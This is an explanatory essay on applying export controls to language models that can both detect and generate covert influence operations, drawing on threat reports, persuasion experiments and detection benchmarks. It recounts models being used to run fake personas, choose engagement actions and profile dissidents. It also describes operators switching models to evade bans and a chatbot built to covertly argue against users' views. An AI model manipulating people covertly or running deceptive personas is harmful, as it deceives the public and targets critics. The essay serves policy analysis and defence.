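# Can export controls and end-use rules govern AI tools that detect and produce influence operations?

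## What are these tools, and what would it mean to control them?

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. They cover weapons as well as items with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers, navigation equipment and nuclear materials. Since 2012, governments have added five categories of surveillance tool to the main international control lists, according to *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). These include spyware, which is software covertly installed on a phone or computer to monitor it remotely.

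A newer debate concerns AI systems that read and write political speech. They can detect coordinated propaganda and help a social network decide which posts to take down. They can also write propaganda, run the fake accounts that spread it, and search millions of posts to identify a government's critics. The spyware rules are the obvious place to look for a model, because they already exist and many of the likely buyers are the same police forces, interior ministries, and intelligence services.

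### The basic terms

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Suppose a public-relations firm writes forty complaints about a planned wind farm and posts them in a town's Facebook group under forty different names. Even if every complaint is accurate, the firm is deceiving readers about who is complaining and how many people are. OpenAI's report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. The campaign it describes promoted a supposed think tank whose website consisted largely of articles copied from elsewhere, many of them real scholarship.

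Moderation means deciding which posts or accounts a service removes, labels, demotes or leaves up. A volunteer who runs a neighbourhood forum moderates when she deletes a post that gives someone's home address. A government that orders a platform to hide criticism is also asking for moderation, at least in the mechanical sense, because a person or program has to sort the posts first.

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. This lets it rewrite an angry note to a landlord as a polite one. It can also label a comment as threatening or harmless, which is the use moderators care about.

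An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. A phone's weather app, for example, uses an API to fetch forecasts from a weather service's computers. AI companies sell access to their models in the same way. The customer sends text, the company's servers run the model, and the servers send text back. Export controls are hard to apply to this arrangement because they cover things that leave the country, and the model stays on the company's servers.

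In everyday speech, "dual-use" describes anything with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as a camera drone that can inspect crops or find targets for artillery. Export law starts with a narrower definition. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the European Union's main law on the subject, defines dual-use items as those with "both civil and military purposes". But it also covers some non-military uses. It has a category of "cyber-surveillance items", specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems, and it treats internal repression as a reason to require a licence. If current law covers AI tools for censorship or propaganda at all, it probably does so through these provisions.

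### One sale, from order to licence

A licence is easiest to explain using a product that the rules plainly cover. Suppose a US manufacturer has an order from a foreign interior ministry for a device that imitates a mobile-phone tower. Nearby phones connect to the device, and its operator can then intercept their traffic and track their owners.

The manufacturer first has to classify the device by checking whether it matches an entry on the control list. *Classify your item*, a guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, explains that each entry on the US list has a five-character code. The first digit gives the broad category, a letter gives the product group, and three more digits identify the entry. The EU list follows the same pattern, and the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance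 items* (2024) put fake phone towers under 5A001.f. An exporter can ask the item's maker for the code, work it out from the technical description, or request an official ruling. If no entry on the US list fits, the item is classed as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence, with exceptions that depend on the buyer, the use or the destination.

The next considerations are the end user and the end use, meaning who will operate the device and for what. The ministry may want it to investigate kidnappings or to follow journalists, and the hardware is the same either way. The Council of the European Union gives exporters warning signs to look for. Some concern the product, such as marketing that advertises covert surveillance or reports that someone has misused a similar item. Others concern the customer, such as close ties to a government with a record of repression. Governments rely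 heavily on the seller to notice these signs, because the seller talks to the customer and sees any unusual requests.

The manufacturer then applies for a licence. In their *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (SIPRI, 2026), Bromley and Brockmann list what an application should contain under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the agreement behind the main common control list: the item's type, quantity, value and specifications, the applicant, the purchaser, the end user if different, and the end use. For surveillance products, they suggest that officials also ask about the contract and any built-in safeguards against misuse.

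The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* sets out how the US processes export licence applications. The Bureau examines the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days, it settles the application, returns it or refers it to other agencies, chiefly the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each agency then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through three committees and, if an agency keeps appealing, to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, but certain steps don't count towards it, including a pre-licence check, in which officials try to confirm that the recipient is real and reliable. If the foreign government blocks the check, the Bureau takes that into account.

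The Bureau may approve the sale, approve it with conditions, return the application without action, or deny it. A condition might restrict where the ministry uses the device or which unit operates it. Before denying an application, the Bureau sends the exporter a letter with its reasons and any changes that could lead to approval. The exporter has 20 days to reply, and can appeal once the denial is final. An approval covers only the item, end uses and parties in the application. A false statement voids the licence from the day of issue, and the Bureau can revoke any licence without notice. Officials may also check on the device after delivery.

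An EU exporter goes through similar steps with a national authority. EUR-Lex's plain-language summary, *Dual use export controls*, says that individual licences last up to two years and that exporters must keep detailed records for five years.

None of this guarantees a refusal. EU rules direct member states to deny a licence to foreign security forces where there is a "clear risk" that the item might be used for internal repression. Yet Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2023 Bulgaria, an EU member, licensed surveillance exports to countries likely to use them for such repression, including Azerbaijan. Staffing also limits how well applications are reviewed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that the part of the Bureau that reviews applications had 217 posts in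 2013 and 218 in 2024, although the Bureau's workload had grown considerably. Officials at other agencies also told the auditors that the Bureau sometimes removed licence conditions they had agreed on, without consulting them. The Bureau replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. Adding AI tools to a control list would therefore require an official to review each sale, but the benefit would depend on the official's time, criteria and political instructions.

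### Lists, catch-alls, named buyers, sanctions and contracts

The phone-tower sale needed a licence under a list-based control because the device's technical features matched an entry on the list. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement of 42 states, keeps the main common list and changes it by consensus. Lists let exporters know in advance which products need a licence, but a product can do a similar job to a listed one without matching its specification. Bromley and Brockmann cite reports of companies selling phone-forensics tools abroad without needing a licence for this reason.

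A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its expected use or user. Article 5 of the EU regulation does this for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. In 2022 the British government widened a catch-all that depends on the buyer. It can apply to unlisted items for the police, security or intelligence services of an embargoed destination, and Britain has added China to those destinations.

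End-user listings name particular companies, agencies or people. The best known is the US Entity List, which covers parties that the government reasonably believes are involved in, or at significant risk of becoming involved in, activities against US national security or foreign policy. Exports to a listed party generally need a licence, even for items that anyone else could receive without one.

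Sanctions freeze assets, ban travel, restrict banking or forbid trade, and a government can aim them at a state, a company or an individual. They do not require a technical description of a product, and governments have used them to act quickly against spyware makers after abuses came to light. The distinction between sanctions and export controls is not always clear. Bromley and Maletta point out that other countries would describe some US prohibitions on selling to particular end users as sanctions.

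Contractual limits are terms that the seller sets. OpenAI, for example, does not allow access to its models from Russia. When it found Russian operators using ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, it closed their accounts without needing a licensing office or a court. But no outside body is required to check whether a company applies its own terms consistently, or at all.

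### Four sample products

These instruments bite differently on different products. The four below are invented, but each stands for a recognisable kind of business.

Product A is a moderation classifier, which a software firm sells to a social network. It scores each post, say 0.92 for harassment and 0.03 for spam, and the network chooses the score at which it hides a post or sends it to a human reviewer. A free-speech group might want a licence requirement for sales to networks under government control, because someone there could easily retrain the "harassment" category to catch insults to the president. The requirement would hurt smaller networks abroad that cannot build a classifier themselves, and their users, who would see more threats and spam while the networks waited for a licence.

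Product B is a monitoring system for a police force. It collects public posts, and a language model summarises them and flags accounts for an officer to look at. Several US lawmakers want much tighter rules for this kind of customer. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed restrictions on every item under its authority bound for the intelligence agencies of more than 40 countries. For police and other security agencies, its proposal covered only items on the control list and only countries under a US arms embargo. Nextgov's *Lawmakers press Commerce to restrict Americans from aiding foreign spy agencies* (2026) reported in August that the rules were still unfinished, and that the lawmakers wanted Americans to need a licence to work with security or intelligence agencies outside a short list of trusted countries. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office, the lawmakers also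 propose cutting foreign surveillance firms off from US suppliers unless the firms swear that they have no security or intelligence agencies outside those countries as clients.

A strict rule on B would also have drawbacks. The Council of the European Union accepts that surveillance tools have legitimate uses in criminal investigations and counterterrorism, but a police force that reads public posts to find a trafficking ring would have to wait for a licence just like one that reads them to find protesters. If the rule described the software rather than the customer, it would also affect researchers who track foreign propaganda, because they need to collect and summarise posts in much the same way.

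Product C is a persona-management system, software that creates and runs many fictitious accounts. One employee might operate two hundred of them. The software tracks each persona's photograph, opinions, posting hours and apparent location, and a language model writes in each one's voice. Election authorities, social networks and any government targeted by such accounts would want C controlled. Sympathetic users whom a control would hurt are harder to find, but they include platforms, which need fake accounts to test their own detectors, and undercover police, who pose as buyers of drugs or weapons. Governments that run covert campaigns would also object, though they are less sympathetic.

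Product D is a general-purpose model that an AI company offers through an API. Customers use it to write code, translate contracts and summarise meetings, and a few use it to write propaganda or sort dissidents. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, want leading AI companies to help curb the misuse of such models by repressive governments that pursue people across borders. Some states have been moving towards controls for other reasons. According to a June 2026 article under Techdirt's *export controls* tag, the US government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone found a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. In October, China proposed curbs on technology exports, including AI, citing national security (PBS News, *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI*,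 2026).

The Anthropic case suggests whom a control on D would harm. The company shut off access to both models, so customers lost them regardless of how they were using them. If the aim had been to stop propaganda, the same measure would have taken a translation tool from exiled journalists and an analytical tool from people who investigate influence operations.

Current surveillance rules depend heavily on what a product's makers intended. The EU definition covers items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, which the Council of the European Union takes to mean that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the design, even if the product can do other things. The fake phone tower clearly meets this definition. Product C's main purpose is deception, not surveillance. Product D has no main purpose until a customer types a request, and the next customer may request the opposite. The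 question is whether rules written for tools with one main purpose can govern tools whose purpose depends on the user.

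## How can one language model both detect and produce influence operations?

A language model can both classify posts and write them because it does each by predicting the next word from the text it receives. If a complaint about a wind farm is followed by a question about whether the writer supports the project, the most likely next word is "no", which classifies the post. If the model instead receives a request for such a complaint, the most likely continuation is a complaint. A developer therefore doesn't need a separate model for each task.

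The public-relations firm could use one model to write forty complaints, each in the voice of a different invented resident. A moderator could then give the same model the finished complaints, and it might detect that they all raise noise, birds and house prices in the same order.

Researchers have already used closely related models to produce propaganda and to detect it. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models to write propaganda articles on given themes. A detector they had trained on news articles classified 99% of the output of Mistral Small 3, a model from the French company Mistral AI, as propaganda. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) used the next version, Mistral Small 3.1, to grade whether other models' answers repeated claims from state-backed propaganda. It agreed with human graders on 92.3% of the main judgements.

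### Six functions and three users

An influence campaign involves more than writing. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates one as a cycle of ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. A platform that wants to stop the campaign does much of the same work, and so does a government that wants to silence its critics.

| Function | Defender | Propagandist | Censor |
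|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and translating posts | Follows a suspected campaign across languages | Learns what people in the target country argue about | Watches public debate, including among exiles |
| Sorting posts by topic and stance | Finds posts that push the campaign's claims | Finds live disputes and receptive groups | Finds posts against the government |
| Grouping accounts that act together | Uncovers a network of fake accounts | Maps communities worth joining | Identifies activists who organise together |
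| Profiling audiences | Works out whom a campaign targets, and warns them | Chooses whom to address and in what tone | Picks out the most influential critics |
| Drafting text | Writes warnings, and test posts for detectors | Writes posts, comments and articles | Writes takedown notices or loyal comments |
| Measuring reactions | Estimates how far a campaign spread | Learns which messages to repeat | Checks whether a banned topic has died down |

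Grouping accounts, seemingly the most defensive item in the table, measures coordination rather than deception. Software converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. It then counts how often two accounts publish near-matches within a few hours and adjusts for how much each account posts. Forty paid personas would score highly, as would forty union members who agreed to post about a strike on the same morning. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) includes the caution that some coordinated patterns don't come from manipulation. A platform would count the union as a false alarm, but a government that wanted to break the strike could use the same result to find the union members.

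### A classifier that reads its policy

Changing what a traditional moderation classifier detects is fairly laborious. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content and train a model on them. The classifier infers the dividing line from these examples and never receives the written policy, so developers have to retrain it if the policy changes.

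gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, takes the policy and the post together and returns a judgement with its reasoning. "The developer always decides what policy to use", according to OpenAI, whose own examples are a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. A team can try out a new version immediately.

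A much shorter policy, invented for illustration, might read:

> Flag any post that shows signs of **coordinated fake accounts**. Do not flag news reports, jokes or private quarrels. Answer 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Send unclear cases to a human reviewer.

Replacing the words in bold with "criticism of officials" doesn't change the model, the software around it or the reviewer's queue. But the network, which had been hiding posts by invented residents, now hides posts by real residents who are angry with the mayor.

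The second policy may well be easier to apply than the first, because a censor can find criticism of the mayor by checking posts one at a time. A single complaint about a wind farm contains little evidence that thirty-nine others came from the same office, and Olejnik and colleagues stress that isolated messages aren't enough to identify a campaign. A defender therefore has to gather posts from many accounts, with their times and connections, before the model has much evidence to use.

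OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than the policy-reading model, and that the new model is too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform carries. OpenAI describes no tests of a policy like the second one, so the model might apply it badly or refuse. A determined censor could also label thousands of critical posts and train an ordinary classifier, as the buyer of Product A, the moderation classifier, might do. A policy-reading model mostly saves that labour, but it also makes the change harder for outsiders to notice. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists the larger version as fitting on one data-centre chip, so a customer can run the model privately and keep the policy in a file that the developer never sees.

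### Why most flags can be wrong

When a classifier's target is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts in a day, and 1,000 of them come from an influence operation. A classifier that catches 95% of the operation's posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 950 posts correctly and 9,990 wrongly.

- Correct flags: 95% of 1,000 = 950
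- False alarms: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- Share of flags that are right: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

More than nine out of ten flags fall on innocent posts, although the classifier correctly clears 99% of innocent posts. There are 999 innocent posts for every one from the operation, so the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the operation's posts that the classifier catches. For half of the flags to be right, the platform would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

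A second model could also recheck the flags. OpenAI does something similar in its own safety systems, where a slower reasoning model checks what small, fast classifiers pick out. If the second model keeps 90% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the false ones, 855 correct flags and about 500 false alarms remain. That makes 63% of the remaining flags correct, but the system misses 95 more posts. The gain will be smaller if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Human reviewers can also help, but at one minute per post, they would need 182 hours to check the original 10,940 flags.

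A platform bears some of the harm when it wrongly silences people, because they are its users and they appeal, complain publicly or leave. A false accusation of working for a foreign propaganda campaign can also damage someone's reputation in a way that a mistaken spam label doesn't.

A censor may be content with the first result. If flagged posts are deleted automatically, a false alarm removes a harmless post, such as a recipe or an argument about football, and people who can't tell what triggered the deletion may become more cautious in general. But a police force that visited the author of every flagged post would make 9,990 pointless visits, and a government that wants its citizens to shop and do business online can't keep deleting their messages at random forever. How much error a censor will accept depends on what happens after a post is flagged, and for automatic deletion, a classifier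 that no responsible platform would use might be good enough.

### How well do detectors work?

The false-alarm rate in real use depends heavily on how the campaign behaves. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels during the 2025 conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They then inserted campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels, with posts written by a language model. They therefore knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign, which researchers can rarely be sure of when they study real ones.

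Detectors that look for identical wording, shared links or simultaneous posting each failed when a campaign avoided that habit. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It found every campaign whose channels each published four campaign messages a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, and it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels. But when each channel published only one vague claim a day, the ten channels it ranked most suspicious included, on average, at most one channel from the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, it had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels.

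In that hardest case, the detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. A simpler detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the pattern to channels that relay the same news agencies or echo one another, which makes them look coordinated. A platform could therefore silence one side more than the other even if its method is politically neutral.

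Other researchers test whether a model can recognise propaganda from its wording. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, found 73% and 80% of the propaganda in two tests, but only 50% and 44% of its flags were right. For *ProBel* (2026), Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues assembled about 48,000 passages in Arabic and English, mostly from news articles. They scored models with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of targets found, where 1 is a perfect score. GPT-5, working from instructions alone, scored about 0.65 in both languages, compared with 0.47 to 0.50 for random guessing. A much smaller open-weight model they trained for the task scored 0.76 in Arabic and 0.74 in English.

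Detection is difficult partly because the concept of propaganda is imprecise. Human annotators in the same project agreed only moderately on which passages used propaganda techniques such as loaded language or appeals to fear. These techniques are also a poor guide to influence operations, because honest columnists use loaded language under their own names, and the supposed think tank that OpenAI uncovered published real scholarship it had copied.

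Account-level detectors have the advantage that they can combine language with behaviour. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, reports that adding language models to bot detectors raises F1 by up to 9 percentage points on one standard test. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026), Liu, Halder and colleagues combined a statistical model of posting times with gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model on which OpenAI based the larger of its two gpt-oss-safeguard models. They described a typical influence account in the prompt and added that such accounts are rare. The combination beat the methods they compared it with on data from five real operations. Here too, the user supplies the definition of the target as text.

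### How persuasive are the models?

An operator first needs a model that will cooperate. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. The share of answers in which a model neither repeated nor strengthened the claim ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and model size didn't explain the difference. Many of the safer models scored well partly because they avoided political content altogether, including harmless posts that a campaigner might legitimately want. All but one of the Chinese-developed models were also 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write factually grounded posts critical of China than to fulfill similar harmless requests. A refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is blocking propaganda or accurate criticism.

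*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) is the largest study of what makes these models persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

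Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be persuasive. It also made them less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so profiling audiences may be less useful to a propagandist than people often fear, at least once a conversation has begun.

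The researchers made a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which bears directly on attempts to control access to the most advanced models. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose each reply from at least a dozen candidates. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9.

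*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had time to prepare and cash incentives. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Their advantage seems to come from how much text they produced. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

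Getting people to act may matter more to a campaign than changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people, built around real petitions. In the second experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed the most minds weren't the ones that gathered the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

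All these participants were paid to take part in a study that exposed them to a persuasive model. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose the topic themselves. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of those users had encountered these arguments. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% still never encountered them. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by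 0.36, or 21 points.

Neither design closely resembles an influence operation. Nobody is paid to listen to a fake account on a social network, and the account lacks the trust that a chatbot builds over weeks of helping someone with everyday tasks, but it can raise its subject at any time. The field experiment suggests that attention is scarcer than good arguments. If so, the accounts that carry the text and the tools for finding an audience would matter at least as much to an operator as the quality of the writing.

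### Does any function serve only one side?

The use of fictitious accounts is the most promising sign that a model is producing an influence operation rather than detecting one, because a moderator doesn't ordinarily need two hundred invented people to sort and review posts. But some platforms use fictitious accounts to test their detectors, and outside researchers create accounts with invented ages or interests to find out what a platform recommends to different users. Olejnik and colleagues run thousands of fictitious accounts, in configurations of up to 100,000 agents, but on a simulated network with a simulated audience.

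Hiding automation has a defensive use in research, although it looks even harder to justify. Detectors trained on past campaigns tend to lose accuracy against operators they haven't encountered. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) addressed this by using data from 20 Twitter campaigns to train simulated operators to evade a detector while the detector trained to catch them. On unfamiliar operators, the resulting detector had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for one trained only on the past campaigns. A blanket ban on evasion software would have covered the simulated operators used to improve the detector.

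Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, found that small models can stay in character through political arguments, and that this consistency also leaves a recognisable pattern that detectors can use. Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into disrupting campaigns and the infrastructure that coordinates them.

In the harmful cases, the software runs fictitious accounts on a live platform, addresses people who haven't agreed to take part, and conceals that a program is writing. Most defensive work can do without at least one of these features. Researchers can use a simulation, a platform can confine its test accounts to staff, and an account that only records recommendations doesn't need to talk to anyone. Undercover police are a harder case because they have to deceive real people on live platforms, but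 an officer usually needs only one or two personas and can type the messages by hand.

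## What do threat reports and leaked documents show about how these tools are used?

Most public evidence of how these tools are used comes from AI companies' threat reports and from the internal documents of firms that build monitoring or propaganda systems. Threat reports describe misuse that the companies found and stopped on their own services. Journalists and researchers publish the internal documents, usually after a leak. Threat reports can be very detailed about what someone asked a model to do, but they are often vague about what happened next. Leaked documents may describe a whole product, though often in sales language.

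### What an AI company can see

An AI company can sometimes connect activities that look unrelated from outside, because people who use a chatbot at work tend to use it for many tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a user who worked Chinese business hours and had ChatGPT write short English comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Communist Party's Central Party School. X accounts posing as Indians and Americans posted the comments. The same ChatGPT accounts turned Chinese articles into long Spanish ones that criticised the United States, and news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them. OpenAI could see that one actor was behind both, while X could see only the comments and the sites' editors only the articles. The operator also asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation, which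 suggests that money changed hands.

OpenAI can see only how its own service is used. Its report *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes banned accounts that probably belonged to people in China who were selling a monitoring tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. They used ChatGPT to write and proofread the tool's sales descriptions. According to those descriptions, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, and looked in particular for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The sellers claimed that their findings had reached Chinese embassies, as well as intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

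One of the accounts also debugged code that seemed to be for the tool. The model that appeared most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, which is not an OpenAI model. It is the small open-weight model that Hackenburg and colleagues later made as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore saw the brochure and some of the debugging, but it never saw the tool running and doesn't know whether anyone deployed it. A monitoring tool also has no audience to count, as propaganda does, and it can work without anyone outside noticing.

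### More requests for monitoring tools

Eight months later, OpenAI described several similar requests in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six Western platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". It would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people in this category were travelling. The proposal didn't define who counted as high-risk.

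Other users asked ChatGPT about particular critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked for the names of the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which included neither the funding source nor the organisers' names.

These requests are better evidence of what officials and salespeople want than of what they have. OpenAI didn't see anyone use ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself, and it couldn't confirm that a government had bought or used either system. It thought the activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT for their own work, and called its findings a "limited snapshot" of how people in this setting use AI.

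In a 2026 case, the customer was the government of Mali, which had an actual surveillance platform. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its seven subjects include surveillance and influence. Axios reported in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that Anthropic banned every account it had tied to the surveillance operations. Mali's government then ran its platform locally with other models. Anthropic has seen other users switch to open models too, once its safeguards or bans became too inconvenient.

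Anthropic says it selected its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical of misuse, so readers can't use them to estimate how common government surveillance with Claude is or which governments do it most. The cases do show that such customers can manage without the strongest models, because none of the surveillance or influence cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

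### A model that decided when to click "like"

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the most automated influence operation in these reports, which was also one of the first Anthropic reported. A commercial operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, all outside the United States. The operator used Claude to give each account a consistent personality and political alignment, write its comments in the right language, and write prompts for image generators.

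Claude also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore the real people's posts it came across, based on the persona and the client's aims. In an ordinary troll farm, an employee would make this decision many times a day for each account. The operator had in effect built Product C, the persona-management system, on top of Product D, the general-purpose model.

The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, a figure that counts everyone they approached, whether or not the person replied or agreed. None of the content went viral, but the operator didn't seem to want it to. The operator favoured moderate political views and long-term engagement. Anthropic thought the messages were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but couldn't confirm that any state was a client.

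OpenAI later recognised the operator as an actor it had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". It made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail. The operator may have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or it may have used both from the start. Either way, neither company could see the whole operation from its own records.

### China's "cyber special operations"

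The fullest account of a state programme comes from a single ChatGPT user. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links this person to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. The plan had six parts:

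- spreading and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents
- using fake accounts and local internet users to stir up complaints about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right sympathies
- directing public anger at US tariffs, to draw attention away from China
- posting positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

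ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked it to polish the text. The report covered five of the six parts, all but the one on Inner Mongolia. The police had apparently gone ahead after the refusal, though without some of the planning help they wanted.

OpenAI's investigators could check part of this because the status report gave the campaign's hashtags. One of them, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", had appeared on X, a blogging site and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, from late October. Few people seem to have seen the campaign's content. None of the videos the investigators found on its YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so the investigators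 probably saw only what was left.

The Takaichi campaign was a small part of the user's work. Other status reports described 300 operators in the user's province and similar teams elsewhere, with thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms. The teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts. They seem to have relied mainly on models they ran themselves, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. According to one update, a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

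These figures come from someone who was reporting to superiors and had reason to exaggerate. The low engagement is more believable because it would not impress those superiors. OpenAI found traces of several other operations the user described, but it couldn't prove or disprove all of the claims, especially those about events offline.

Counting views also misses much of the harm, because many operations targeted a single person. According to the user, operators provoked a dissident called Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his. In November 2025 OpenAI's investigators found that X had restricted the real account and that imitations filled the search results, although they couldn't confirm that the reports had caused the restriction. Operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone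 for another dissident, Jie Lijian, who was alive. The user also described officers who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident abroad about breaking the law. Some of the status reports claimed that people had posted less or given up entirely.

Monitoring and influence were parts of the same job in this programme, which may be its most important feature for export law. The teams profiled critics, chose from over 100 recorded tactics, wrote the posts and reported on the results. A licensing rule that covered only surveillance software, or only propaganda software, would miss part of this work.

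### Contractors and front organisations

Private companies do some of this work for governments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described accounts that probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company. The company's clients were provincial governments in China. The team wrote English comments and made images claiming that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. X accounts posted these beside links to real news stories. The team also posed online as immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States.

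This team used ChatGPT for a good deal of office work, asking it for code to automate logins across several platforms and for edits to a report on running Facebook accounts. The report recommended starting with believable posts about daily life, keeping backup accounts, and combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, whom the "cyber special operations" had also targeted.

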